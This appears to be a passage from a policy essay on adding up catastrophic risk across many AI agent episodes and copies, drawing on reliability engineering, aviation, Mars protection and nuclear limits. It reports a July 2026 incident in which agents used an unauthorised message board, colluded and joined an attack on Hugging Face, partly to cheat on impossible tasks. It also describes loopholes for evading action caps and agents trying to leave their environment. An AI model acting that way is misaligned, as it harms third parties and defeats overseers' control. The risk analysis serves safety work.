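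Parfit's point refutes a rule that treats every risk below the threshold as zero. Huemer's version of the threshold avoids this objection because it still weighs small risks against benefits, although it does not limit their total. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses a related weakness called partition sensitivity, where a threshold's result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If a machine has a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by fire and a separate 0.6% chance of causing one by flood, neither risk reaches a 1% threshold, but together they come to about 1.2%. A threshold therefore has to apply to the total chance of catastrophe from all causes.

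In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that how much risk an artificial agent should take on people's behalf depends on whom it represents. A user faces one choice, while a designer or regulator is responsible for a great many choices by similar systems, and an attitude to risk that is reasonable for the single choice can be unreasonable for all of them together.

Suppose a system that sends out rescue teams can, in each emergency, either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. In a single emergency, many people would choose the certain rescue. Over 100 independent emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. The designer therefore has a strong reason to prefer a system that takes the gamble.

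For an irreversible catastrophe, the aggregate view favours caution instead. Successful rescues can offset failed ones over a long series, but a catastrophe ends the series. A user who starts one episode faces a 0.5% risk, while a designer responsible for ten faces 4.9%. Similarly, the delivery robot's direct route is better for one trip but worse for a hundred.

### A total limit, a price or a ban

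A limit on the total risk of a series removes the incentive to divide a deployment, because ten short episodes count as much toward the limit as one long episode with the same total risk. However, the first episode it forbids may be identical to the last one it permits. Someone also has to decide when the series starts and ends, and which operators' episodes it includes.

Huemer prefers to weigh a risk in proportion to its probability. If a violation that is certain counts against an act with some finite weight $W$, a probability $p$ of a violation counts against it with weight $pW$. The act is worthwhile if its benefits are greater. A single act with a 4.9% risk has a weight of $0.049W$ against it. Ten episodes at 0.5% each have the same total weight if the operator counts an episode's weight only in the runs that reach it without a violation, so dividing the deployment into episodes gains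 nothing.

A fixed penalty for failure does not cap the total risk. It also requires a figure for $W$, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximising expected utility may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of outcomes such as human extinction. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts as eight expected deaths. Many people would accept that figure for one decision, but an operator making many decisions, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, would have to assess risks that nobody can measure.

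A ban on a type of act, such as giving the system control of nuclear weapons, avoids setting a risk threshold, provided that people can recognise the type. A ban on acts that will cause a catastrophe does not avoid this, because nobody can be certain which acts those are, and someone must still decide how much risk to permit. Huemer makes a similar point about theories that forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, since people may be sure of their intentions but unsure who is innocent. Even a clear ban does not limit the total risk from the acts it permits.

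### Limiting the length of autonomous action

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting a series of actions without requiring a probability for each one. He uses "AI agent" to mean a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, for example by searching the web or running software tools. He assumes that developers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves. He wants to control the risk that thousands or millions of individually harmless actions could together lead to a global catastrophe.

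Under the proposal, regulators would cap the number of actions an agent may take before a human has to intervene. They would raise the cap gradually, allowing $T$ actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions have very low risk. An agent that needs more must consult a human and continue under careful supervision. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed cap and their safety evidence. Osogami prefers counting actions to monitoring the state of the world, because nobody can observe everything that might matter in an open environment. He also argues that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the danger of agents that do much of their reasoning after training.

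Capping the number of actions in a sequence limits exposure rather than probability. If each action had a hazard of at most one in a million, a cap of 1,000 actions would keep the risk of one sequence below 0.1%. Without a figure for the hazard, the cap gives no such guarantee. Raising the cap gradually doesn't provide that figure, because developers cannot test every sequence. Even with only ten possible actions, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of 20 actions. Osogami accepts that length does not measure risk directly, but argues that longer sequences allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones.

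The cap also depends on what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting steps with outside effects, such as commands to other software, and perhaps ignoring each word the agent produces. An agent could then write a program that sends 1,000 commands and start it with a single command. Developers would define what an action is and how to count it. Osogami says they have an incentive to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work, but this also gives them an incentive to count fewer actions. He leaves open how to make an agent stop reliably at its limit. He accepts that malicious operators could exploit technical loopholes, and proposes legal penalties for doing so.

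If human approval restarts the count and the supervisor approves every request without much thought, an agent can take a million actions in 1,000 permitted sequences. The cap would then let small risks add up, just as the threshold on each episode does. A further limit on the total number of actions would prevent this for one agent.

When several agents work on the same task, Osogami would count their actions together, as those of a single network. He would require agents that cooperate without a central controller to report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. A thousand such agents could take a million actions in total, even if each stopped after 1,000, without anyone counting the total.

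## Copies of one system and failures they share

A thousand agents that each take 1,000 actions take a million actions between them. If every action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending everything, the probability of catastrophe is 63%, the same as for a single agent that takes all million actions. More generally, suppose that $N$ copies run $n$ episodes each, with a hazard of $p$ per episode, and that the failure of any copy is a catastrophe for all of them. If the copies are independent,

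$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no catastrophe})=\left[(1-p)^n\right]^N=(1-p)^{Nn}.$$

A fleet of 1,000 copies reaches 10,000 episodes after ten each, perhaps within a day, so people have less time to notice a problem than with one system. The formula gives the same result whether one system or the whole fleet runs those episodes. It assumes that the copies fail independently, which is rarely true of copies of the same software.

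### Why copies fail together

Engineers who study common-cause failures distinguish the root cause, such as a design error, from the coupling factor, which exposes several items to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, include shared design, software, procedures and environment among the coupling factors. Copies of a language model usually share most of these. They run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a flaw in one copy is present in every copy. They also receive similar inputs. If a popular website changes, thousands of copies may encounter the same unfamiliar page on the same day.

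Copies can also send each other messages or edit the same files, so one copy's mistake can become another's input. Reliability engineers call this a cascading failure and often exclude it from common-cause failures, because the mistake starts in one place and spreads. Cutting the connections between copies stops a cascade, but the copies can still fail in the same way because they have the same weights.

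### A flaw in every copy or in none

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, every episode has a hazard of 0.001, and without it the hazard is zero. The mean hazard is $0.1\times0.001=10^{-4}$. An operator who puts this mean into the independent formula for 10,000 episodes gets

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx63\%.$$

The correct figure is

$$0.1\times\left[1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000}\right]\approx10\%,$$

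because catastrophe is impossible without the flaw and almost certain with it.

| Episodes, over all copies | Independent formula | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.995% | 0.95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0% |

The same holds for any uncertain hazard. Let $P$ be the unknown hazard that all the episodes have in common, and suppose that they are independent once $P$ is known. For $m$ episodes,

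$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-P)^m\right]\;\ge\;\left(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\right)^m,$$

so the true probability of at least one failure is never higher than the independent formula gives for the mean hazard. This is because the shared flaw makes failures bunch together. If failures were repairable, the 10,000 episodes would contain one failure on average in both cases. With independent episodes, that one failure might turn up in any fleet. With the shared flaw, nine fleets in ten have no failures and the tenth has about ten. Nine of those ten add nothing to the probability that at least one occurs.

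The inequality also applies to 10,000 episodes of one system, since a single system either has the flaw or lacks it. The inequality is consistent with the survival formula, which uses the hazard given survival so far. That hazard starts at $10^{-4}$ and falls, because each safe episode is evidence against the flaw. The error comes from treating the hazard as constant at $10^{-4}$.

Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one failure, up to the limit set by Boole's inequality. If exactly one robot in a fleet of 100 has a battery that will destroy it, each robot has a 1% chance of destruction, but the fleet is certain to lose one.

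Catastrophe is less likely with the shared flaw, but limiting use does less to prevent it. Halving the number of episodes from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 63% to 39% if failures are independent, but only from 10.0% to 9.9% with the shared flaw. Finding and repairing the flaw would reduce the probability far more.

### When catastrophe needs several failures

Some systems can tolerate a few failures. Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots, each with a 0.001 chance of being destroyed on a given day, and that it can survive the loss of nine robots but not ten. If the robots fail independently, the company loses one a day on average, and the probability of losing ten or more is about $1.1\times10^{-7}$. If they always fail together, that probability is $10^{-3}$, about 9,000 times higher.

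| How failures are related | At least one robot fails | At least ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63.2% | 0.00001% |
| All fail together or none does | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw that gives each robot a 10% chance of failing | 1% | 1% |

Every robot has the same 0.001 chance of failing in all three rows, so tests of individual robots could not distinguish the rows. Dependence lowers the chance of at least one failure but can raise the chance of a joint failure by several orders of magnitude. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk if one copy can cause a catastrophe by itself, but can greatly understate it if a catastrophe requires many copies to fail, or a safeguard to fail along with the system it guards.

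The probability of ten or more failures can be higher than it is under complete dependence, as the last row of the table shows. The expected number of failures is one, so this probability can be as high as 10%. It would be 10% if exactly ten robots failed on one day in ten, a different ten each time.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure probability $q$ into an independent part and a part due to events that disable the whole group:

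$$q=(1-\beta)\,q+\beta q.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose that a plant has two safety valves, that each fails to close with probability 1%, and that $\beta$ is 5%. The probability that both fail is approximately

$$\left[(1-\beta)\,q\right]^2+\beta q\approx0.00009+0.0005=0.00059,$$

about six times the independent figure of 0.0001. A third valve of the same kind lowers it only to about 0.0005. However many valves the plant adds, the probability can't fall below $\beta q$.

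With $\beta=5\%$, the probability that the company loses at least one robot in a day falls only from 63% to 61%. The probability of losing ten or more rises to about $5\times10^{-5}$, nearly 500 times what it would be if failures were independent. A small shared part of the failure probability can therefore account for almost all the risk of a joint failure.

Engineers estimate $\beta$ from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing electronics and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. They also report criticism that its scores seem arbitrary. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a similar range for well-designed equipment and notes that components with the same design, environment or maintenance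 can have larger values. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) adapts the model to software in nuclear control systems, using a checklist whose worst possible score gives 30%. These checklists provide no basis for assigning a low value to thousands of copies with identical weights.

The model also assumes that a common cause disables either one component or all of them. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says that plant operators have mostly replaced it for this reason with models in which some but not all components can fail together, although it remains useful when data are scarce. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which estimates the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If 100 failure events in groups of three pumps include 95 that disable one pump, three that disable two and two that disable all three, the alpha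 factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

Joint failures matter even when only some of the robots fail. Under the shared flaw in the last row of the table, if one robot fails, any other particular robot also fails with probability 10%. A beta-factor model with $\beta=10\%$ gives almost the same figure for every pair. But the probability of losing ten or more robots is 1% with the flaw and only about 0.01% in the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures* similarly calibrates several models to agree on every pair of components. The models still differ in how simultaneous failures grow with the number of components, so data on pairs alone can't determine how likely a large joint failure is.

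### Correlated errors between language models

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent worked first and then handed its work to a second. They scored the results by fixed rules rather than with a language model. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If two agents each failed independently on 20% of tasks, both would fail on only 11% of the tasks on which at least one did.

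This figure is not an estimate of $\beta$ for catastrophes, because some tasks may be too hard for almost any agent, a bad handover can spoil the next agent's work, and the failures were ordinary. But the association fell significantly when the experimenters replaced one agent with a different model, so part of it comes from using the same model twice. Choosing the different model from another company did not reduce the association significantly further.

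Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined many more models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, pairs that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for those similarities, which suggests that models may share more of their errors as they improve.

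The same research includes a simulation in which companies use language models to screen job applicants, and each company interviews the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error. But the simulation shows that when models agree, joint outcomes that would be rare under independence can become common.

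Polling several models therefore helps less than it appears to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Programmers met this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that such programs do not fail independently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) recounts that Eckhardt and Lee published a statistical model of joint errors in 1985, and that Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to programs written by different methods. Writing programs separately does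 not make their failures independent if some inputs are harder for all of them. If one input in ten is hard and each program fails on 10% of hard inputs but never on easy ones, each program fails on 1% of all inputs. Two separately written programs would then both fail on 0.1% of inputs, ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 coincident failures, where about 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Similar errors persisted across programming languages and agents, and many came from a few weaknesses in the specification given to every agent. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures considerably, but by less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

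*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring this shortfall as the fraction of the expected gain that voting achieves. If single programs are right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote of three should be right 97.2% of the time. A group that reaches only 91.8% has achieved a quarter of the expected gain.

An operator can also drop the assumption of independence, but the resulting guarantees are often weak. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the chance that all four succeed on the same task is 32% if they are independent, but could be anything from 0% to 75% without any assumption about dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often agents succeed together. With ten such measurements on a four-stage process, they could guarantee a success rate of at least 24.6%, and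 with fourteen, at least 41.2%. They also prove that fitting a wrong model of dependence can produce false confidence, because more data narrows the estimate around the wrong value. Their method avoids this problem, but it needs outcomes frequent enough to count, so it can't be used to measure joint catastrophes.

### The July 2026 incident

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warned in February that agents built on the same model or tools might fail together, but it described the evidence from deployed systems as limited. A large example came in July from an internal test at the AI company OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, each meant to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents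 communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident mainly to that model.

The agents did not act independently. About 20% of those on the board were taking part in the attack until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share rose to over 90% within hours. If several hundred agents had each decided separately, with a fixed probability of joining, the share would have varied by only a few percentage points.

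Messages explain much of this spread, but not all of the dependence. Many agents had similar tasks, some impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them the same reason to look for a way to cheat. They also used the same software repository, where they could notice one another. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had begun using a different one about five hours earlier. OpenAI had also erased an older board two days before by replacing the repository. The same behaviour therefore seems to have arisen more than once without being passed on by message, as one would expect from a shared cause. METR's evidence cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the tasks and the repository.

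METR studied only agents that had used the board, so the 90% figure does not describe the tens of thousands of others. Its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they expect that some errors remain.

Messages between copies also complicate probabilistic limits, because they change how likely each copy is to fail. Suppose a copy working alone has a 0.1% chance of discovering a dangerous method. Among 1,000 independent copies, the chance that at least one discovers it is 63%. If a copy that discovers the method tells all the others, and every copy uses it, the chance that all 1,000 fail is also 63%. Each copy's risk has risen from 0.1% to 63%, so tests of isolated copies would underestimate it more than 600-fold.

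How far an error spreads depends partly on how the agents are connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement, where correct information could take another path, still completed 53% of tasks, while those in chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. Alternative paths might also help a harmful message get around a blocked connection.

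### Varied models

Using several different models can weaken a coupling factor, but it also introduces more flaws. In the shared-flaw example, a single model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over 10,000 episodes. If the operator divides the episodes equally between two models, each with its own independent 10% chance of a flaw, the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe rises to 19%. With ten models, it is 48%. When any single failure is a catastrophe, using more models increases the risk unless the additional models are safer.

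Variety can help if catastrophe requires several models to fail, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose again that losing ten of 1,000 robots is a catastrophe, that all robots with the same model fail together with probability 0.001, and that different models fail independently.

| Number of models | Robots per model | Chance of losing at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
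| 2 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00001% |

As long as each model runs ten or more robots, adding models only adds ways to lose ten at once. But if catastrophe required losing more than half the fleet, two models would be enough to reduce its probability from one in a thousand to one in a million.

The case for variety is strongest for a safeguard, when harm occurs only if the safeguard and the system it checks fail together. A monitor built on a different model is less likely to have the same blind spots as the system, and the results of Bhardwaj and colleagues support using one. The other studies suggest that the improvement will be smaller than it would be if the two models failed independently, especially if both work from the same flawed instructions. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid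 mixed equipment because it is more complex and maintenance staff may make more mistakes.

### Staggered deployment

Releasing copies in stages doesn't remove a shared flaw but can reveal it before most copies are running. In the example where the flaw has a 1% chance of existing and gives each robot a 10% chance of failing, suppose the company first runs 20 robots for a day. If the flaw exists, the chance of losing none of them is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. If the company cancels the release after any loss, the probability of losing ten or more robots on the first day of full operation falls from 1% to about 0.12%.

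This works only if the early failures are survivable, visible and caused by conditions that the first robots meet. A flaw triggered by a particular date would not show up in a trial that ended the day before. Later copies also have to be separate from earlier ones. In the July incident, OpenAI launched further groups of agents after the message board was running, and agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. Starting later did not protect them, because the earlier agents' messages were still there.

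If the first failure is the catastrophe, a staged release loses most of its advantage. If there is a 10% chance that the system has a flaw with a hazard of 0.001 per episode, a trial of 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the flaw exists, the trial still has a 90% chance of finishing without a failure, and the operator will then release all the copies.

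## Setting a total limit and dividing it among runs

An operator who plans to release every copy of a system needs a limit on the total risk from all of them. Regulators have set such limits for airliner fleets, missions to other planets and nuclear reactors. They usually start with the overall risk that people will tolerate, then divide it into limits that each designer can work to. These methods only partly apply to AI, because the rest of a fleet can keep flying after a plane crash, while a single AI failure may be irreversible.

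### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires every catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft, and it is catastrophic if it kills at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats this as a requirement on total exposure, which engineers can also express as a failure rate.

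The FAA's figure for the rate is an average of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, which goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They decided that all the systems on a new aircraft together should do no worse than that tenth. Adding up the risk of every hazard proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

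$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

The figure of 100 is a convention. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

A condition can meet the rate without meeting the definition. Suppose that 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in all. A condition with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour then has a 26% chance of occurring at least once, and 100 such conditions would cause about 30 accidents. The FAA also accepts probabilities up to $3 \times 10^{-9}$ as "on the order of" $10^{-9}$, which raises the chance for a single condition to 59%. It warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

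Designers usually reach such small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of several faults, which is valid only if the faults are independent. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of shared causes, such as a fire, a bird strike or a mistake in the specification. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. A flaw in a model's weights would violate a rule like this unless an independent safeguard prevented the harm.

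Another FAA rule protects the aircraft in a fleet whose risk is well above average. Suppose that a crash requires two faults, and that the first can stay hidden for many flights. The average risk may be tiny because few aircraft have the hidden fault, but those few are one fault away from a crash. The FAA limits the probability that the hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000, and limits the risk on an aircraft that has it to about $10^{-5}$ per hour. In the FAA's worked example, one pair of faults has a combined probability of $10^{-9}$ but still fails the test, because the first can stay hidden for 1,000 hours and is present with a probability of 0.4%, above the 0.1% limit. A similar rule would also protect the surviving robot on the icy road, which the operator could sacrifice under a limit on average risk.

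An average over time can also hide a short period of danger. If a fault can cause a crash only on landing, with a probability of $10^{-8}$, its average over a ten-hour flight is $10^{-9}$ per hour. The FAA tells designers to use the probability per flight in such cases, which here is ten times the limit. An AI agent's risk should be measured the same way if it can do irreversible harm only during the few minutes when it holds an administrator's password.

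After a crash, investigators can study the wreck and the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type until the manufacturer corrects the fault. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft in service, with the help of its other rules, have remained acceptably safe. It could learn this only because flying continues after an accident. If a failure ended all later episodes, nobody could set a limit, watch the record for fifty years and then decide whether the limit was strict enough.

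### One in a thousand for a planet

Planetary exploration is a closer precedent. If microbes from Earth multiplied on Mars, scientists might never again be able to study the planet in its original state. Hall calls such study a "once-in-forever opportunity" in *Planetary Quarantine*, an account of NASA's precautions.

COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, set a limit of one in a thousand on the total probability that missions would contaminate a planet during the "period of biological exploration", the time needed to search the planet for life. Hall dates this limit to 1964. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* dates it to 1969 and gives narrower limits for 1964, including a probability below one in 10,000 that a lander carries a single living organism.

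To divide the total, planners had to guess how many missions would fly. In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys or orbiters. Equal shares would have given each mission about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. COSPAR allotted fractions of the total to different nations, and NASA divided the American part among its missions. According to Hall, NASA's method generally favoured flybys and orbiters, because accurate guidance could often keep their risk low without expensive sterilisation. The Mars probe Mariner 4 received $4.5\times10^{-5}$. The two Viking launches, which carried landers as well as orbiters, received $10^{-4}$ each, together a fifth of the world total. If all 90 missions had received $10^{-4}$, the sum would have been nine times the limit.

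Each project then had to show that it stayed within its share. The calculation multiplied the number of microbes by the probability of each step towards contamination:

$$P_c=N_0\,R\,P_S\,P_I\,P_R\,P_g.$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of organisms aboard before sterilisation, and $R$ is the fraction left afterwards. The other factors are the probabilities that an organism survives the journey ($P_S$), that the spacecraft reaches the surface ($P_I$), that the organism escapes from the spacecraft ($P_R$) and that it grows on Mars ($P_g$).

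Nobody knew the last factor, $P_g$, and estimates made between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Suppose that a mission has a share of $10^{-4}$ and that the three probabilities before $P_g$ multiply to 1%. The spacecraft may carry 100 microbes after sterilisation if $P_g=10^{-4}$, the value a US advisory board recommended in 1970, or 100 million if $P_g=10^{-10}$, the lowest figure in a 1978 review. Under the same total limit, the spacecraft therefore needs severe sterilisation with the first estimate and hardly any with the second.

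In 1984 COSPAR stopped centring its policy on the total probability of contamination and began sorting missions into categories, each with its own precautions. A lander that does not search for life or enter regions where microbes might grow may carry up to 300,000 heat-resistant spores on its surfaces. One that searches for life must generally be sterilised to cut this number to about 30, at least for the parts that handle samples. Engineers can check such a standard on the ground. The categories do not state an assumption about $P_g$, but as the National Academies point out, anyone who also wants the probability of contamination to stay below a certain value is still making one.

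Missions also stopped sharing a fixed period of exploration. Unless an orbiter is as clean as a lander, it must have at least a 99% chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95% chance of staying there for 50. Both periods restart with each launch, so the limit is renewed each time and the total risk has no cap. If 20 orbiters each just met the 50-year requirement and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would hit Mars within its 50 years would be 64%, though an impact need not contaminate the planet. Universe Today's *What Islands Can Teach Us About Planetary Protection* reports a NASA limit of 0.1% on the probability of contaminating Mars in any single mission. Ninety missions at that level would have a total risk of 8.6%, although COSPAR once meant 0.1% to be the limit for all of them together. In the same article, Daniel Brener and Charles Cockell of Edinburgh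 University criticise such models for treating contamination as a numbers game, and look instead to the study of how species colonise islands.

Mars is a better model than aviation for a shared catastrophe, because contamination by any one country would end the series for every country at once. The Mars case still differs from AI in two ways. People would survive the contamination, though they might not notice it for decades. The limit for Mars also had a natural end, because the search for life there could one day be complete, whereas nobody expects AI use to end.

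### One in ten thousand per reactor-year

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses guidelines of about $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core and $10^{-5}$ for a large early release of radioactive material. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, cites both figures and stresses that they are not observed frequencies.

Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. Limits on core damage serve as a stand-in because engineers can calculate that risk more easily. Plants in different regions endanger different people, so the full limit applies to each plant regardless of how many reactors there are. With about 440 reactors in the world, a core damage rate of $10^{-4}$ per reactor per year would mean a damaged core somewhere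 about every 23 years.

The record has been somewhat worse. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. That makes five in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, compared with the two expected at a rate of $10^{-4}$, and there were smaller accidents at early reactors. If the five were independent, the chance of at least that many would be about 5%. But one tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. If Fukushima counts as one event, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 32%. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on whether a common-cause failure counts once or three times. The record doesn't test compliance with the American guideline, because four of the five reactors were in other countries.

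The two NRC figures also divide a limit along a chain of events. If core damage occurs at the permitted rate, at most one such accident in ten may lead to a large early release. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* applies this method to a settlement that has a certain kind of emergency once every ten years. If the permitted risk of serious harm from such emergencies is $10^{-4}$ per year, the crew may fail to restore the system in no more than one emergency in a thousand. An operator of AI agents could set a requirement for its safeguards the same way. If agents try to leave their permitted environment about once a year and the limit is $10^{-4}$ per year, the safeguards may fail in at most one attempt in 10,000.

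Core damage usually closes one reactor permanently while the rest of the industry continues, but a single accident can close other reactors too. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

### From flight hours to agent-hours

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. In a year, they would accumulate

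$$30{,}000\times8{,}766\approx263\text{ million agent-hours}.$$

If each agent had an independent $10^{-9}$ chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year would be $1-e^{-0.263}$, or 23%. That hourly rate would be dangerously high for this platform, even though it sounds very strict for a single aircraft.

| Hazard per agent-hour | Expected failures in a year, if failures were repairable | Chance of at least one, if independent |
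|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 26 | almost 100% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.26 | 23% |
| $3.8\times10^{-11}$ | 0.01 | 1% |
| $3.8\times10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The first row matches aviation better, because the British regulators allowed $10^{-7}$ per hour for all of an aircraft's systems together and $10^{-9}$ per hour for each failure condition.

These figures assume that the agents fail independently. For a hazard of $10^{-9}$, Boole's inequality gives a maximum probability of 26% without that assumption, only slightly above the 23% calculated with it. If all 30,000 agents could fail only at the same moment, the yearly probability would be about one in 114,000, the same as for a single agent. An operator would need strong evidence before relying on such a favourable pattern.

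An agent-hour is also a poor unit in some respects. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, and a faster model could double that without adding any hours. Exposure also grows as more agents are deployed. Keeping the total risk at 1% over ten years with a constant 30,000 agents would require a hazard of about $3.8\times10^{-12}$ per agent-hour. If the number of agents doubled every year, the hazard would have to be about $3.7\times10^{-14}$, about a hundred times lower.

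### What AI rules and company frameworks count

AI rules mostly apply their thresholds to individual models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the act doesn't specify a probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, takes its scope from both laws and applies to covered models that OpenAI has released to the public and to some that it uses internally.

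Companies also attach conditions to the stages of a model's development and deployment. The original August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

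OpenAI has proposed a further unit, the training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, but they recommend thresholds that would block a run, for instance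 if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. Such a threshold limits a warning sign, which is easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe.

None of these units measures the total risk across copies, years and companies. Suppose each training run had a safety case that correctly estimated a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Five companies that each completed 20 runs a year would complete 1,000 in ten years, with a total risk of 63%. A developer could avoid this by stating in the safety case how many copies and hours it covers, since both are part of the deployment context, and by writing a new case before exceeding either limit.

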